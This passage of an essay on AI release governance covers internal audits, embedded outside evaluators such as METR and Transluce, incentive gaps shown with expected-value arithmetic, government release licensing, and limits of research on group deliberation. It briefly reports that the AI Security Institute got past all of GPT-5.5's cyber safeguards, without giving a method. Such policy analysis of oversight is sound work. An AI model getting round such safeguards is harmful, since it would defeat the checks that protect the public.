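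Schuett admits that executives can gain control of an audit team, that audits add friction, and that they work only if the auditors can recognise bad practice. Another layer of review can also make people less careful. If test staff assume the auditors will catch mistakes, and the auditors assume the tests are sound, the two checks together could catch fewer mistakes than one careful check.

Outside evaluators who work inside the company could be more independent. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR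 can publicly object to a redaction.

Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier need the company's approval to publish. A favourable report from one of them is weaker evidence than the same report from METR, because readers cannot know whether an unfavourable one would have been published.

Critics doubt that the arrangement is large or independent enough. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose who evaluates them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they evaluate. Anthropic's first choice was the consultancy Accenture,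 with which it already ran a joint business group.

Evaluators also need information from employees. OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly while working with outsiders, and thezvi worries that this will discourage others. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, an evaluator who cannot hear junior staff's doubts may miss a crucial fact. Thezvi also objects that none of OpenAI's first four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety commitments.

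OpenAI and the research organisation Transluce plan to carry out a second study in early 2027, in which Transluce would receive information about how test results affect release decisions. The study could show whether bad results change what OpenAI does, but it would not reveal what committee members thought before they met.

### Taking the decision away from the company

Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra but should not have been the one to decide. A company gains from releasing a model, while other people bear much of the harm if it proves dangerous.

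Suppose a release would earn a company $2 billion and benefit its customers by another $1 billion, but would have a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of damage. If the company could pay for only $20 billion of that damage before going bankrupt, its own expected loss would be $0.2 billion, well below the $2 billion it would earn. For society as a whole, the expected damage of $5 billion would exceed the $3 billion of benefits. A perfectly rational committee that served only the company's owners would still approve the release, and better discussion would not change its decision.

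OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general address this by requiring directors to consider only the company's mission in safety decisions. But a rule about motives is hard to enforce, and these agreements don't bind OpenAI's competitors. Transformer points to another problem with relying on companies. The AI Security Institute found a way around all of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards after six hours of expert effort. OpenAI said it had fixed the weakness, but the institute could not properly test the final version before the release.

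A government agency with the power to refuse a release could require that test. *Certified Safe* (2024) urges governments to seriously consider such a system, but recommends preparatory steps before applying it to the most advanced models. An agency without enough experts might approve whatever a developer gave it, or refuse everything it did not understand. Like the FDA, it might also be too cautious for fear of blame. It would probably need an expert committee of its own, so the questions about appointments, shared evidence and voting would remain.

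### How far the evidence applies

Most of the experiments on group discussion used students, and many offered them a few dollars or nothing. Experts do not necessarily behave differently. Experienced board members did about as badly as students on a hidden-profile task, and FDA advisers sometimes followed earlier votes. But neither the board members nor the advisers were judging a product on which their own employer's future might depend. Higher stakes could make members of a release committee prepare more carefully, or make them more afraid to object.

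The groups were also usually strangers who met once. Members of a release committee may work together for years and learn whose warnings tend to be right, but also which warnings annoy the chief executive. A single session can show that discussion shifts opinions, but not which of these lessons will have more influence after several releases.

Without published votes, outsiders cannot check any of this, and even a company that kept good records would learn slowly. A committee that reviewed a model every 110 days would make about 33 decisions in ten years. Suppose discussion reversed the members' first majority in five of them, four times towards release. This would be weak evidence of a risky shift, because if reversals were equally likely in both directions, at least four out of five would go the same way 37.5% of the time. Several companies could learn faster by giving the same independent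 researcher anonymous records of their members' judgments before and after each discussion.
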